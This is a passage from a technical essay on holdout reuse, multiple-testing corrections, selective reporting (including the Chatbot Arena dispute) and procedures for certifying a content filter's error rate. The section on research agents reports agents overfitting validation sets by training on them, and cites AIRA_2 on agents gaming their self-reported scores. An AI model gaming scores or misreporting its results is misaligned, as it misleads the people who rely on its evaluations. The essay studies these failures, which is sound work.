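Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because most of them split one test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. One speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public examples, and the top submissions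 scored about one point higher on the private part. With that many queries, a majority vote on a two-class task of the same size would have scored about 99% on the public part by pure overfitting. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because speech recognition has more than two classes and no single team made all the submissions.

Five of the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy were exceptions, with much larger gaps in accuracy between the public and private parts of the test set. One had not split its data randomly, and the others had very few test examples or drew them from very few people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, ten times as many as in the content-filter example. They also found more gaps than chance would produce in most of the competitions they examined closely, especially among the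 top submissions, although the gaps were small.

Mania and colleagues suggest that these results arise because competing models make many of the same mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if they erred independently. The union bound therefore overstates the risk, as it does for the correlated filters discussed earlier. With 50,000 test images and a margin of one point, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models from a fixed list, and their refined bound allows about four times as many. They also prove a bound for adaptive queries, but it improves on the worst case only when the classifiers an analyst might submit are similar enough.

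Similarity between models is less reassuring at low error rates. Any two mixtures of the 6% filters agree on about 95% of messages, more than the ImageNet models do, yet the provider still halved the observed error count with 100 queries. Similarity limited the gain to about three points, compared with 10 for random classifiers, but three points is still too much for a certificate with a 5% target.

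*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that attacks on a test set gain less when there are many possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a content filter has only two and so gets the least protection. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason overfitting may be limited: many analysts use a score only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which gives them much less information than the exact scores could provide.

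### Language models and research agents

In the 2019 studies, people submitted models by hand. An automated research agent is a language model that writes training code, runs it and revises it after seeing the score, and it can make hundreds of queries. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested agents built on Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. The agents could query a validation set, which serves as the holdout set here, up to several hundred times per task. They saw only scores, and their instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."

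In all eight tasks, performance on the validation set stayed close to performance on separate data that the agents never queried. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. To test this, they had another agent compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave the result to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original performance, or did better, in 38 of 41 cases. A message that short can't contain many details of particular validation examples.

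They then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples themselves, telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means and, in several tasks, using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The agents had often trained directly on the validation examples. At all 38 of these checkpoints, and at six of the other 64, fresh agents working from short descriptions failed to reproduce the advantage.

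The second experiment changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it does not show what an aggressive agent would do with scores alone. The majority vote needs only scores, and an agent that can write code could implement it in a few lines.

Bertran and colleagues also ran the agents with one-bit feedback, which told them only whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. One-bit feedback also makes a valid bound possible, because it limits the number of different answer sequences an agent can see. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 queries and at most seven improvements, a Hoeffding margin for the final model is 4.7 points. Bertran and colleagues calculate tighter margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points for classification. These margins hold only if the provider fixes both limits before the first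 query and the agent has no other source of information about the validation set, such as examples it memorised in training.

Other evidence on agents is less favourable. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle-style competitions for agents. In those experiments, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. The gap probably overstates the harm, because choosing the best of many submissions by test score also favours those that were lucky on the test set.

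Language-model benchmarks raise a further difficulty because they combine many tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* considers evaluators who report the best score under any task weighting a user requests. Many more submissions can then come first in some ranking, and each new first place reveals more about the hidden test set.

### Why preserved rankings do not rescue a certificate

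Most of the reassuring evidence concerns comparisons between models. If the model that does better on an old test set usually does better on new data, a researcher can use the old benchmark with some confidence to choose between two architectures. A certificate, however, concerns one filter's error rate, which a correct ranking does not bound.

The best CIFAR-10 model in the study by Recht and colleagues also ranked first on the new images, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The harder images probably account for most of this increase, but the stable ranking does not rule out reuse as a cause. If feedback had improved every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged even though every error rate was too low. The 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues could not explain may have nothing to do with reuse, but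 a checker would have to rule out reuse before accepting a 5% certificate from such a test set.

Even the small effects in the Kaggle study would be serious for a certificate. On fresh data, a filter with a true error rate just above 5% passes about 4.3% of the time. If repeated queries lower its expected error rate on the holdout set by half a point, it passes about 16% of the time. If they lower it by one point, to about 4%, it passes about 41% of the time. A one-point bias might not change the winner of a competition, but it makes a false certificate almost ten times as likely.

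## Tests that were run but not reported

Each correction for multiple testing requires a count, such as how many filters the provider tried or how many times it queried the holdout set. The file that supports a certificate doesn't contain this count, so the checker can usually get it only from the provider.

### Two histories behind the same file

Suppose one provider tests a single filter once and counts 38 errors. Another tests 20 filters on the same 1,000 messages and deletes all but the best result, which is also 38 errors. As with the provider that adjusted its filter to the test messages, the second file doesn't show how the result was obtained, so the two files could be identical.

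The checker will therefore accept both the honest provider's file and the selective provider's, or reject both, however strict its rule is.

The two histories nevertheless have very different false-certification rates. A provider whose filters have a true error rate just above 5% gets a false certificate 4.3% of the time if it tests one filter and, as calculated earlier, 59% of the time if it submits the best of 20 independent ones. Suppose half the providers have filters like these and the other half have filters with a true error rate of 3%. If each provider runs one test, about 4% of the certificates they submit are false. If each tests 20 filters and submits the best, about 37% are false, although every file passes the same checks.

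The fewer errors a filter makes, the more hidden tests the provider could have run without invalidating the certificate. By the union bound, a filter with 28 errors would pass even if the provider had tested 100 filters, and one with 24 errors would pass even if it had tested 1,000. A checker who sees 24 errors can therefore ask whether the provider is likely to have hidden more than 1,000 tests. With 38 errors, a single hidden test would invalidate the certificate. This reasoning holds only if the provider chose its candidate filters before testing any of them. After enough adaptive queries, even a filter with no errors on the holdout set may be no better than random guessing.

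### Concealed tests, forgotten tests and forking paths

A provider can produce the selective file without meaning to deceive anyone. An engineer who tests a filter in March and sees it fail may have no record of the test by June, when a colleague tests its successor on the same messages. Automated research agents make such lapses more likely because they can run hundreds of tests, and someone who receives only an agent's final model may never learn how many other models failed. Leaving out failed tests inflates the false-certification rate by the same amount whether the provider hid them or forgot them.

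The rate can also rise when the provider runs only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A forking path is a choice in the analysis that could have gone another way had the data looked different. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the test and $\phi$ the details of the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. A researcher who fixes the details in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$, while one who fishes for a result computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many versions $j$ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that many researchers instead compute $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single test whose details depend on the data, so they would have run a different test on different data.

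The same can happen with the content filter. Suppose the 1,000 messages include 100 of each of ten types. Before running the test, the provider sees that song lyrics account for the most errors. It decides that the labels for lyrics must be unreliable, drops that type and certifies the filter for the rest of the traffic. On the remaining 900 messages, the exact binomial test allows at most 34 errors. If the true error rate is just above 5% for every type, the certificate is false whichever type the provider drops. The filter would pass in 5.0% of samples if the provider had chosen the type before seeing the errors, but it passes in about 13% when the provider drops the type with the most errors.

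Gelman and Loken give a real example of this kind, from a study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. Its main result was not significant among American participants when the researchers used the same survey scale as in Denmark. It became significant after they removed two items they judged unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but this one clearly depended on the data.

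In the content-filter example, the provider follows a rule with ten possible outcomes, so it could list ten tests and correct for them. Real providers seldom have such a rule. Without one, this provider might have responded to a different pattern of errors by dropping two types, relabelling the disputed messages or leaving the data alone, and it probably doesn't know which it would have done. A correction would require the whole function $\phi(\cdot)$, but the provider ran only one test and has seen the function's value for only one data set, so nobody can list all the tests it might have run.

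Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. When Gelman and Loken criticised the study, Beall and Tracy replied that they had not searched their data for significant results, and pointed to an earlier paper as proof that they had set out to test that one hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them but argue that the hypothesis could be tested in many ways. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the other days. Both studies found significant results.

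Gelman and Loken admit that this criticism may seem unfair, because it depends on a guess about what researchers would have done with other data. They answer that a p-value is itself a claim about data that might have occurred but didn't. The same is true of a certificate, because its failure probability covers every sample the provider might have drawn.

Asking the provider how many tests it ran may not help. A dishonest provider will answer "one", and a forgetful provider may do the same. A provider that followed a forking path, choosing its test after seeing the data, will truthfully answer "one" because it ran only that test.

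### How quickly undisclosed choices add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of such choices by simulating psychology experiments. They drew 15,000 random samples with no real effect, usually with two groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one of the analyses open to the researcher gave a p-value below 0.05. The middle column of the table gives a similar choice for the content filter.

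| Choice open to the researcher | Similar choice for the content filter | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | Change the definition of the loss | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | Label more messages after a failure | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | Reweight messages by language | 11.7% |
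| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | Drop a type of message | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | | 14.4% |
| The first three together | | 30.9% |
| All four together | | 60.7% |

A researcher would need to run about 18 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, to have a 60.7% chance of at least one false positive. The rates for a content filter would differ, since its test set is much larger and the choices are slightly different. But each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses, so a few minor decisions can do as much harm as testing many filters.

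Simmons and colleagues also produced an absurd result with real students. They reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the control song (p = 0.040). The data were genuine and the calculation was correct, but the report left out that the experiment had included 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also recorded many other measures, checked for significance after roughly every ten participants and stopped when it suited them. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

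Recomputing the published p-value from the data on the 20 students would have confirmed it. Simmons and colleagues therefore doubt that publishing raw data solves the problem. A researcher who can leave a condition out of the article can presumably leave it out of the data file too.

Simmons and colleagues also reject correcting for the number of choices, because nobody knows how many contributed to a given result, and a rule for counting them would itself leave room for choice. They propose instead that researchers list every variable and condition, preferably with the word "only", and also report the results without any exclusions or adjustments. An omission then makes the list a false statement, and someone may later be able to prove it false. The equivalent for a certificate would be a signed declaration that the provider tested only this filter on these messages. They concede that their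 rules can't reveal unpublished studies or stop someone who is willing to lie.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A dispute over Chatbot Arena shows how selective reporting can work with AI systems. On this public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and tried to identify the anonymous models. They found that providers could test several unreleased variants at the same time and then choose which to release. The leaderboard did not show the scores of the others.

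"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the gain in two other ways. They ran a simulation but report its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

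LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues let the variants differ, which they chose arbitrarily. That seems a fair criticism. It also points out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but a provider exploits that noise by keeping the best of several scores. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average score about 20 points too high.

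LMArena has a stronger argument about votes cast after a model's release. The provider couldn't have used these votes to choose a variant, so the bias shrinks as they accumulate. LMArena calculates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that private testing helps providers find models that really are better, and that the policy has been public since March 2024 and open to every provider.

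In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. Simon Willison, who covered the dispute on his blog, was disappointed that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that a provider can still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena could do both, because it runs the tests itself and has a full list of them. A checker who receives a certificate from a provider usually has no such list, and no new data arrive to correct a lucky result.

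### What evaluation reports leave out

Published evaluations often lack the details needed to repeat even the tests they report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

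These gaps make selective reporting harder to notice, but they are not evidence of hidden tests, since a provider may have forgotten to record a setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

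Even a complete evaluation card would not give a checker the test history. Reuel and colleagues left pilot runs and commitments made before testing out of the card's fields because published documents seldom record them. They assign both to other systems, such as preregistration.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that developers can leave out their weaker benchmark results when they publish. They also cite a Gemini model for which Google reported a score of 71.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while outside researchers measured 65.2%. Differences in how the two groups ran the test could explain at least part of the gap.

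Randomised trials of how AI affects people's work have similar problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the choice of model, prompts, data preparation and analysis among these trials' "hidden degrees of freedom", and notes that researchers often fail to report such details. A provider that uses a language model to label its test data must also choose which model to use. None of these sources counts hidden tests, which would be hard to count from published reports alone.

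### Whether each claim needs only its own test

Some statisticians deny that other tests matter. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) attributes the clearest objection to Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argues that a test with a 5% chance of rejecting a particular true null hypothesis keeps that chance whether the researcher runs one test or a billion. Adjusting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. Rothman also thinks adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything, which he considers contrary to the basic premises of empirical research.

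Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, extends the argument to tests that a researcher doesn't report. The chance of at least one false pass among $k$ independent tests is $1-(1-\delta)^k$, and Rubin counts in $k$ only the tests on which the claim depends. Suppose a researcher compares men and women on three political attitudes and will claim that they differ in political orientation if any one attitude shows a difference. Then $k$ is 3, the chance is 14.3% when $\delta$ is 0.05, and Rubin agrees that the researcher must adjust for multiple testing. But if the researcher looks at 100 correlations, tests the largest and makes a claim about that one alone, Rubin sets $k$ at 1, even if the researcher never mentions the other 99. He also argues that testing for a gender difference in several European countries and reporting only the French result may bias a claim about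 Europe, but not a claim about France.

Rubin and Rothman are right about a filter that someone picked without regard to its test result. Suppose the provider publishes results for all 20 filters, and a customer needs filter 7 because only that one runs on the customer's hardware. If filter 7 is just over the limit, it has a 4.3% chance of passing, and the other 19 tests don't change that. For this customer, correcting for 20 tests would only make good filters fail more often.

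The argument fails when the provider submits filter 7 *because* it passed. Suppose the researcher in Rubin's example tests 20 countries, none of which has a real gender difference, and reports whichever result is significant. A false claim about France appears in at most 5% of such studies, but many of the others report a false result for another country, such as Spain or Poland. If the samples are independent, 64% of studies have at least one false result, even though the rate for each country is still 5%. Similarly, each of the provider's 20 filters has a 4.3% chance of passing, but the provider has a 59% chance of getting a false certificate. The 59% rate is the one that matters to the checker, because it has to rely on whichever filter the provider submits.

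Rubin could answer that 59% is the error rate for a joint claim about all 20 filters, and that the certificate contains no such claim. That is true of the certificate's wording, but the checker also relies on the promise that the provider's procedure has at most a 5% chance of producing a false certificate. Rubin also argues that readers can judge a scientific hypothesis by its plausibility and other theoretical merits, regardless of how the researcher arrived at it. This helps less with a certificate, because a checker has hardly any theory for judging whether a particular filter errs on 4% or 6% of messages and must rely almost entirely on the error count.

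Bonferroni adjustment (the union bound) controls the chance of any false rejection even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, as Frane points out in a reply to Rothman. It therefore supports a separate statement about each hypothesis, so the complaint about a universal null hypothesis is also mistaken as applied to certificates. A provider that corrects for all 20 filters can certify every filter that passes, without assuming that all 20 are bad.

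Opponents of adjustment do not defend hiding tests. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects that adjustment makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran, but it still recommends describing those tests and the reasons for them. Rubin writes that nothing in his argument condones the "nondisclosure of potentially relevant information". A checker needs that information to decide whether his argument applies, because they cannot tell from the file alone whether the provider chose the filter because of the result it gave.

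## Learn then Test: correcting for a declared list of settings

A provider can fix in advance which tests count by listing them all in the certificate. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this idea in Learn then Test, a method for choosing the settings of a trained system. The provider declares every setting it might use, tests all of them on one calibration set, and certifies those that pass after a correction for multiple testing.

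### The method and its guarantee

Suppose the provider wants a threshold for the content filter's harm score at which the total error rate is at most 5%. It takes these steps:

1. Train the filter on other data and freeze it.
2. Declare a finite list of settings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$, here 20 thresholds.
3. For each setting, state the null hypothesis that its risk is too high, $R(\lambda_j)>\alpha$.
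4. Compute a valid p-value $p_j$ for each null hypothesis from the 1,000 calibration messages.
5. Apply a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at $\delta$, so that the chance of certifying even one setting with too high a risk is at most $\delta$.
6. Return the set $\hat\Lambda$ of all settings that pass. If none pass, issue no certificate.

The guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\lambda)\le\alpha \text{ for every } \lambda\in\hat\Lambda\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

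The proof uses step 5, which shows that the procedure makes no false certification with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it makes none, every setting in $\hat\Lambda$ has a risk of at most $\alpha$, which is trivially true if $\hat\Lambda$ is empty.

The simplest procedure that satisfies step 5 is the Bonferroni correction, which uses the union bound from earlier and passes a setting if $p_j\le\delta/N$. It is valid however the tests depend on each other, which matters here because all 20 tests use the same messages.

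Because the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the provider may choose among them for any reason, including their results on the calibration messages. If five thresholds pass, it can ship the one that blocked the fewest harmless messages. Angelopoulos and colleagues say users can do this "without concern about double-dipping".

That is true of the certified risk but not of the measure that guided the choice. If the provider also advertises the share of harmless messages that its chosen threshold blocked, that figure is the best of five results and is probably too low. A checker who cares about it needs a separate bound for it.

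### A p-value for graded losses

For a loss of 0 or 1, the p-value is the binomial sum used so far. For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. With an average loss of $\hat R$ on $n$ cases, it is

$$p^{\mathrm{HB}}=\min\Big\{e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

where $h(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The first term is the tighter Hoeffding bound. The second is Bentkus's inequality, by which no loss between 0 and 1 can do worse than the binomial case by more than a factor of $e\approx2.72$.

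Taking the smaller of the two p-values does not raise the chance of a false pass here, although it usually would. Both are upper limits on the same probability, that of an average loss as low as the one observed, so the smaller one is too.

Suppose a missed threat counts as a loss of 1 and a blocked joke as a loss of 0.1, and a setting misses 20 threats and blocks 150 jokes. The total loss is 35. The two terms are 0.072 and 0.039, so the p-value is 0.039. The setting would pass if the provider tested it alone. If the provider tested 20 settings with the Bonferroni correction, a setting would need a total loss of at most 29 to pass.

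The formula can be very conservative when losses vary little. If every message had a loss of exactly 0.04, the average would almost certainly be below 0.05, but the p-value would still be 0.22. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues instead recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adapts to the variance and clearly performed best in their numerical comparison.

### Bonferroni, fixed-sequence and graph-based testing

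With 20 settings, Bonferroni tests each at $0.05/20=0.0025$, which gives the limit of 31 errors found earlier instead of 38.

The provider can avoid much of this drawback if it has a good idea beforehand of which settings will do well. In fixed-sequence testing, it declares an order as well as a list. It tests the first setting at the full $\delta$, moves on to the next if that one passes, and stops at the first failure. No correction is needed because the procedure can certify a setting whose true risk is too high only if it passes the earliest such setting in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

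Suppose earlier data suggest that the filter makes the fewest errors at the 8th of the 20 thresholds, and slightly more at each threshold above it. The provider would like the highest threshold that qualifies, because it blocks the fewest messages. It declares the order 8, 9, 10 and so on, and gets these results:

| Threshold | Errors | Bonferroni (limit 31) | Fixed sequence (limit 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
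| 8 | 29 | Certified | Certified |
| 9 | 31 | Certified | Certified |
| 10 | 34 | Not certified | Certified |
| 11 | 37 | Not certified | Certified |
| 12 | 41 | Not certified | Fails, testing stops |
| 13 | 38 | Not certified | Not tested |

The provider can ship threshold 11, whereas Bonferroni would have allowed nothing higher than 9. Threshold 13 stays uncertified even though its count is within the limit. The provider also has to test the thresholds in a good order. If it began at threshold 1, which blocks nearly everything, it would fail the first test and certify nothing.

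If the provider is unsure where the good settings are, it can start testing at several places and divide $\delta$ among the starts. Two starts give a limit of 36 errors on each path, and four give 34. With 20 starts, each setting again begins with the Bonferroni limit of 31.

Graph-based testing is more general. Bretz, Maurer and colleagues developed it for clinical trials, which typically have few endpoints. The provider gives each setting a share of $\delta$ and declares where that share will go if the setting passes. For example, suppose settings A and B each start with 0.025, and if either passes, its share goes to the other. A makes 33 errors and B makes 37, so their p-values are 0.006 and 0.031. At 0.025, A passes and B does not. A's share then goes to B, which passes at the full 0.05. Bonferroni would have certified only A. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first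 setting starts with all of $\delta$ and, whenever a setting passes, its whole share goes to the next.

| Procedure | Most errors that still pass | What the provider must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 20 settings | 31 | The list |
| Fixed sequence, four starts | 34, until the first failure on each path | The list, order and starts |
| Fixed sequence, two starts | 36, until the first failure on each path | The list, order and starts |
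| Fixed sequence, one start | 38, until the first failure | The list and order |
| Graph-based | Depends on the share held, up to 38 | The list, starting shares and transfers |

The choice of procedure can matter less than these limits suggest when calibration data are plentiful. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 calibration images to test 1,001 thresholds for labelling objects in photographs, allowing half the labels to be false on average. The median photograph received five labels under Bonferroni and six under fixed-sequence testing.

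### An experiment with a million settings

The hardest test of the multiple-testing procedure in Learn then Test involved an image classifier with two thresholds. The first determined which images the system rejected as too unlike the training data. For the remaining images, the system returned a set of possible labels, and the second threshold determined how large that set was.

Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted to guarantee both that the system would wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary images and that the label set would miss the true label for at most 1% of accepted images. They set the failure probability at 10%. For each pair of thresholds, the null hypothesis was that at least one of the two risks exceeded its limit, and the p-value was the larger of the two risks' p-values. Testing two risks this way needs no further correction, because a pair that violates a limit can pass only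 if the p-value for that limit falls below the cutoff, and the chance of that is already at most the cutoff.

Each threshold could take 1,001 values, which makes about a million pairs. A Bonferroni correction would have tested each pair at a significance level of one ten-millionth. On 8,000 accepted images, that would allow about 37 missed labels, compared with 68 if only one pair were tested. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead used graphs to pass the error budget from cautious pairs towards more useful ones.

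They randomly split CIFAR-10 images 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 8,000 and measuring the results on the other 2,000. The graph-based procedure violated the limits in 10% of splits, exactly the permitted rate, although 2,000 images measure a 1% risk only approximately. The calibrated system also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, so it did not meet its targets by accepting everything.

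An appendix shows how easily a list of settings can come to depend on data. The score for unusual images ranged only from 0.890 to 0.899, so just nine of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds would have fallen in the useful range. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled the score by hand and noted that they could have used the training data to do this. A checker would want to know which images they had looked at when rescaling, because a grid fitted to the calibration scores is not fixed in advance.

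### Using separate data to shorten the list

When a system has several settings that interact, nobody may know a good order for the tests beforehand. The provider can learn an order from part of its data and run the tests on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this method split fixed-sequence testing. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) extends it to controlling some risks while minimising something else, such as the amount of computation.

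Pareto Testing has two stages. On the first part of the data, the provider looks for settings that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting improves on one measure without doing worse on another. It discards the rest and orders the ones it keeps by estimated p-value, smallest first. On the second part, it runs fixed-sequence testing in that order at the full $\delta$, then picks the setting that passed and needs the least compute. The second part of the data did not influence the list or the order, so the guarantee holds however the provider searched in the first stage.

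Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that can run faster if it drops words from the input, stops at an early layer or leaves out some of its attention heads (parallel components within each layer). Combining 20, 18 and 18 thresholds for these shortcuts gave 6,480 settings. They aimed to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy relative to the full model. They repeated the experiment, with a failure probability of 10%, on 50 to 100 random splits of the data for each of five text-classification tasks.

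Of all the valid methods, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation on every task and at every accuracy limit. Split fixed-sequence testing did worse because it orders settings by p-value alone and ignores how much computation settings of similar accuracy need. On the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the valid methods chose a setting that broke the accuracy limit in fewer than 10% of splits. The rate was above 10% for methods that tested each setting without a correction, or that picked the setting needing the least computation among those that appeared to satisfy the limit.

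For the content filter, a Bonferroni correction over 6,480 settings would allow only 22 errors on 1,000 messages, or 2.2%. If the provider uses 500 messages for the search, each setting in the sequence may make up to 16 errors on the other 500, or 3.2%, the same limit as in the single split test described earlier. The provider also has less to disclose, because it must account only for the ordered list it had when it opened the second 500 messages, not for anything it tried on the first 500.

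### Risks that move in one direction

A risk that can only rise with the threshold, such as the rate of missed threats, needs no correction. The rule that Bates and colleagues use for their risk-controlling prediction sets starts at the safest setting and moves to riskier ones for as long as the upper confidence bound on the risk stays below $\alpha$. This amounts to fixed-sequence testing in an order determined by the loss, so the provider does not need to declare an order, and its list of settings can even be a continuous range.

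However, this shortcut works for only one target level. The proof depends on the setting at which the true risk crosses $\alpha$, and that setting changes with $\alpha$. A provider that looks at the whole curve of miss rates against thresholds and then decides that 6% would be a better compromise than 5% has stepped outside the proof. (The earlier case in which the provider could choose the target level afterwards involved a single fixed filter.)

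*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) solves this with upper bounds that hold for all thresholds simultaneously, so the provider may pick any threshold after seeing the data and certify the bound for that threshold. The simplest such bound is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For 1,000 messages and a 0-or-1 loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, its margin is 3.87 points at every threshold, the same as the simple Hoeffding margin for one threshold. That margin is large when error rates are low. With 30 missed threats, the bound is 6.87%, compared with about 4% from the exact binomial bound for a threshold fixed in advance.

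Bounds of this kind also exist for risks that can move in both directions, but Angelopoulos and colleagues found them much weaker than multiple testing. The bound they derived for false labels was very conservative until there were around 100,000 calibration cases.

### When calibration data may do more

With Learn then Test, analysts can use the calibration data to choose a setting from a list, but they must write the list without using those data. Three papers from 2026 work out how much further the calibration data can influence the choice of settings.

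The systems that Baghi studies can acquire more inputs before they answer. For example, a content filter might read only the message, or first fetch the sender's posting history. Baghi wants the error limit to hold separately for each combination of inputs the system may have when it answers. The limit can fail to hold when a calibrated cutoff also decides which cases fall under each combination, as in his example with zero coverage.

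His solution is to certify whole policies, each of which specifies what to acquire, when to stop and when to answer. The provider fixes a family of policies in advance, for instance with confidence cutoffs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It then tests each policy on each combination of inputs, using a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. It may use the same data to pick any policy, provided the system declines to answer on the input combinations where that policy failed its test.

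A provider can easily break the last condition. Suppose the chosen policy failed for cases where it had only the message text. If the provider then makes the system fetch the posting history in those cases instead of declining, those cases join the group that has both inputs. The certificate for that group no longer applies, because it covered a different mix of cases. The modified policy is valid only if it was also in the family from the start.

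Testing all the pairs reduces the share of cases the system answers. On benchmarks with an error limit of 10%, the system answered 35.0% of cases when Baghi validated each input combination separately, and 30.5% when he used the simultaneous test. But a single calibration for all the combinations together let the error rate in the worst group reach 14.5%.

For scores that use class counts, Chopra's condition for safe reuse is that moving one count from another class to the class being scored must never make that class look more plausible. A filter with nine calibration messages, five whose right answer is "allow" and four whose right answer is "block", can violate this condition. It multiplies its raw score for each answer by that answer's count plus one, so the weights are 6 for "allow" and 5 for "block".

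Before weighting, the raw scores favour the right answer by 2.5 to 1 on the "allow" messages, by 4 to 1 on the "block" messages, and by 3 to 1 on a new message that should be blocked, so the new message falls between the two groups. After weighting, the right answer has a probability of 0.75 on the "allow" messages, 0.77 on the "block" messages and 0.71 on the new one. The new message now fits its true label worse than all nine calibration messages, so a 90% conformal set leaves out the right answer. If the new message had counted towards its own class, as the others did, both weights would be 6. Its probability would again fall between those of the two groups, and the set would include "block".

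A weight that never increases as the count rises meets Chopra's condition, but it may not make the sets smaller. In one population he constructs, a valid rule shrinks the average set from 1.15 labels to 1.03, while in another the same rule enlarges it from 1.00 to 1.59. Among 55 rules, he found no clear advantage over ignoring the counts, so a provider seems to have little reason to risk larger sets.

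*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with decisions made in stages, where only cases that pass the first threshold go on to the second. Its main method gives each stage a fresh part of the calibration data. Coverage then holds on average over calibration draws, even if the provider refits its model between stages using the earlier parts. But the method needs enough calibration data for all the stages combined.

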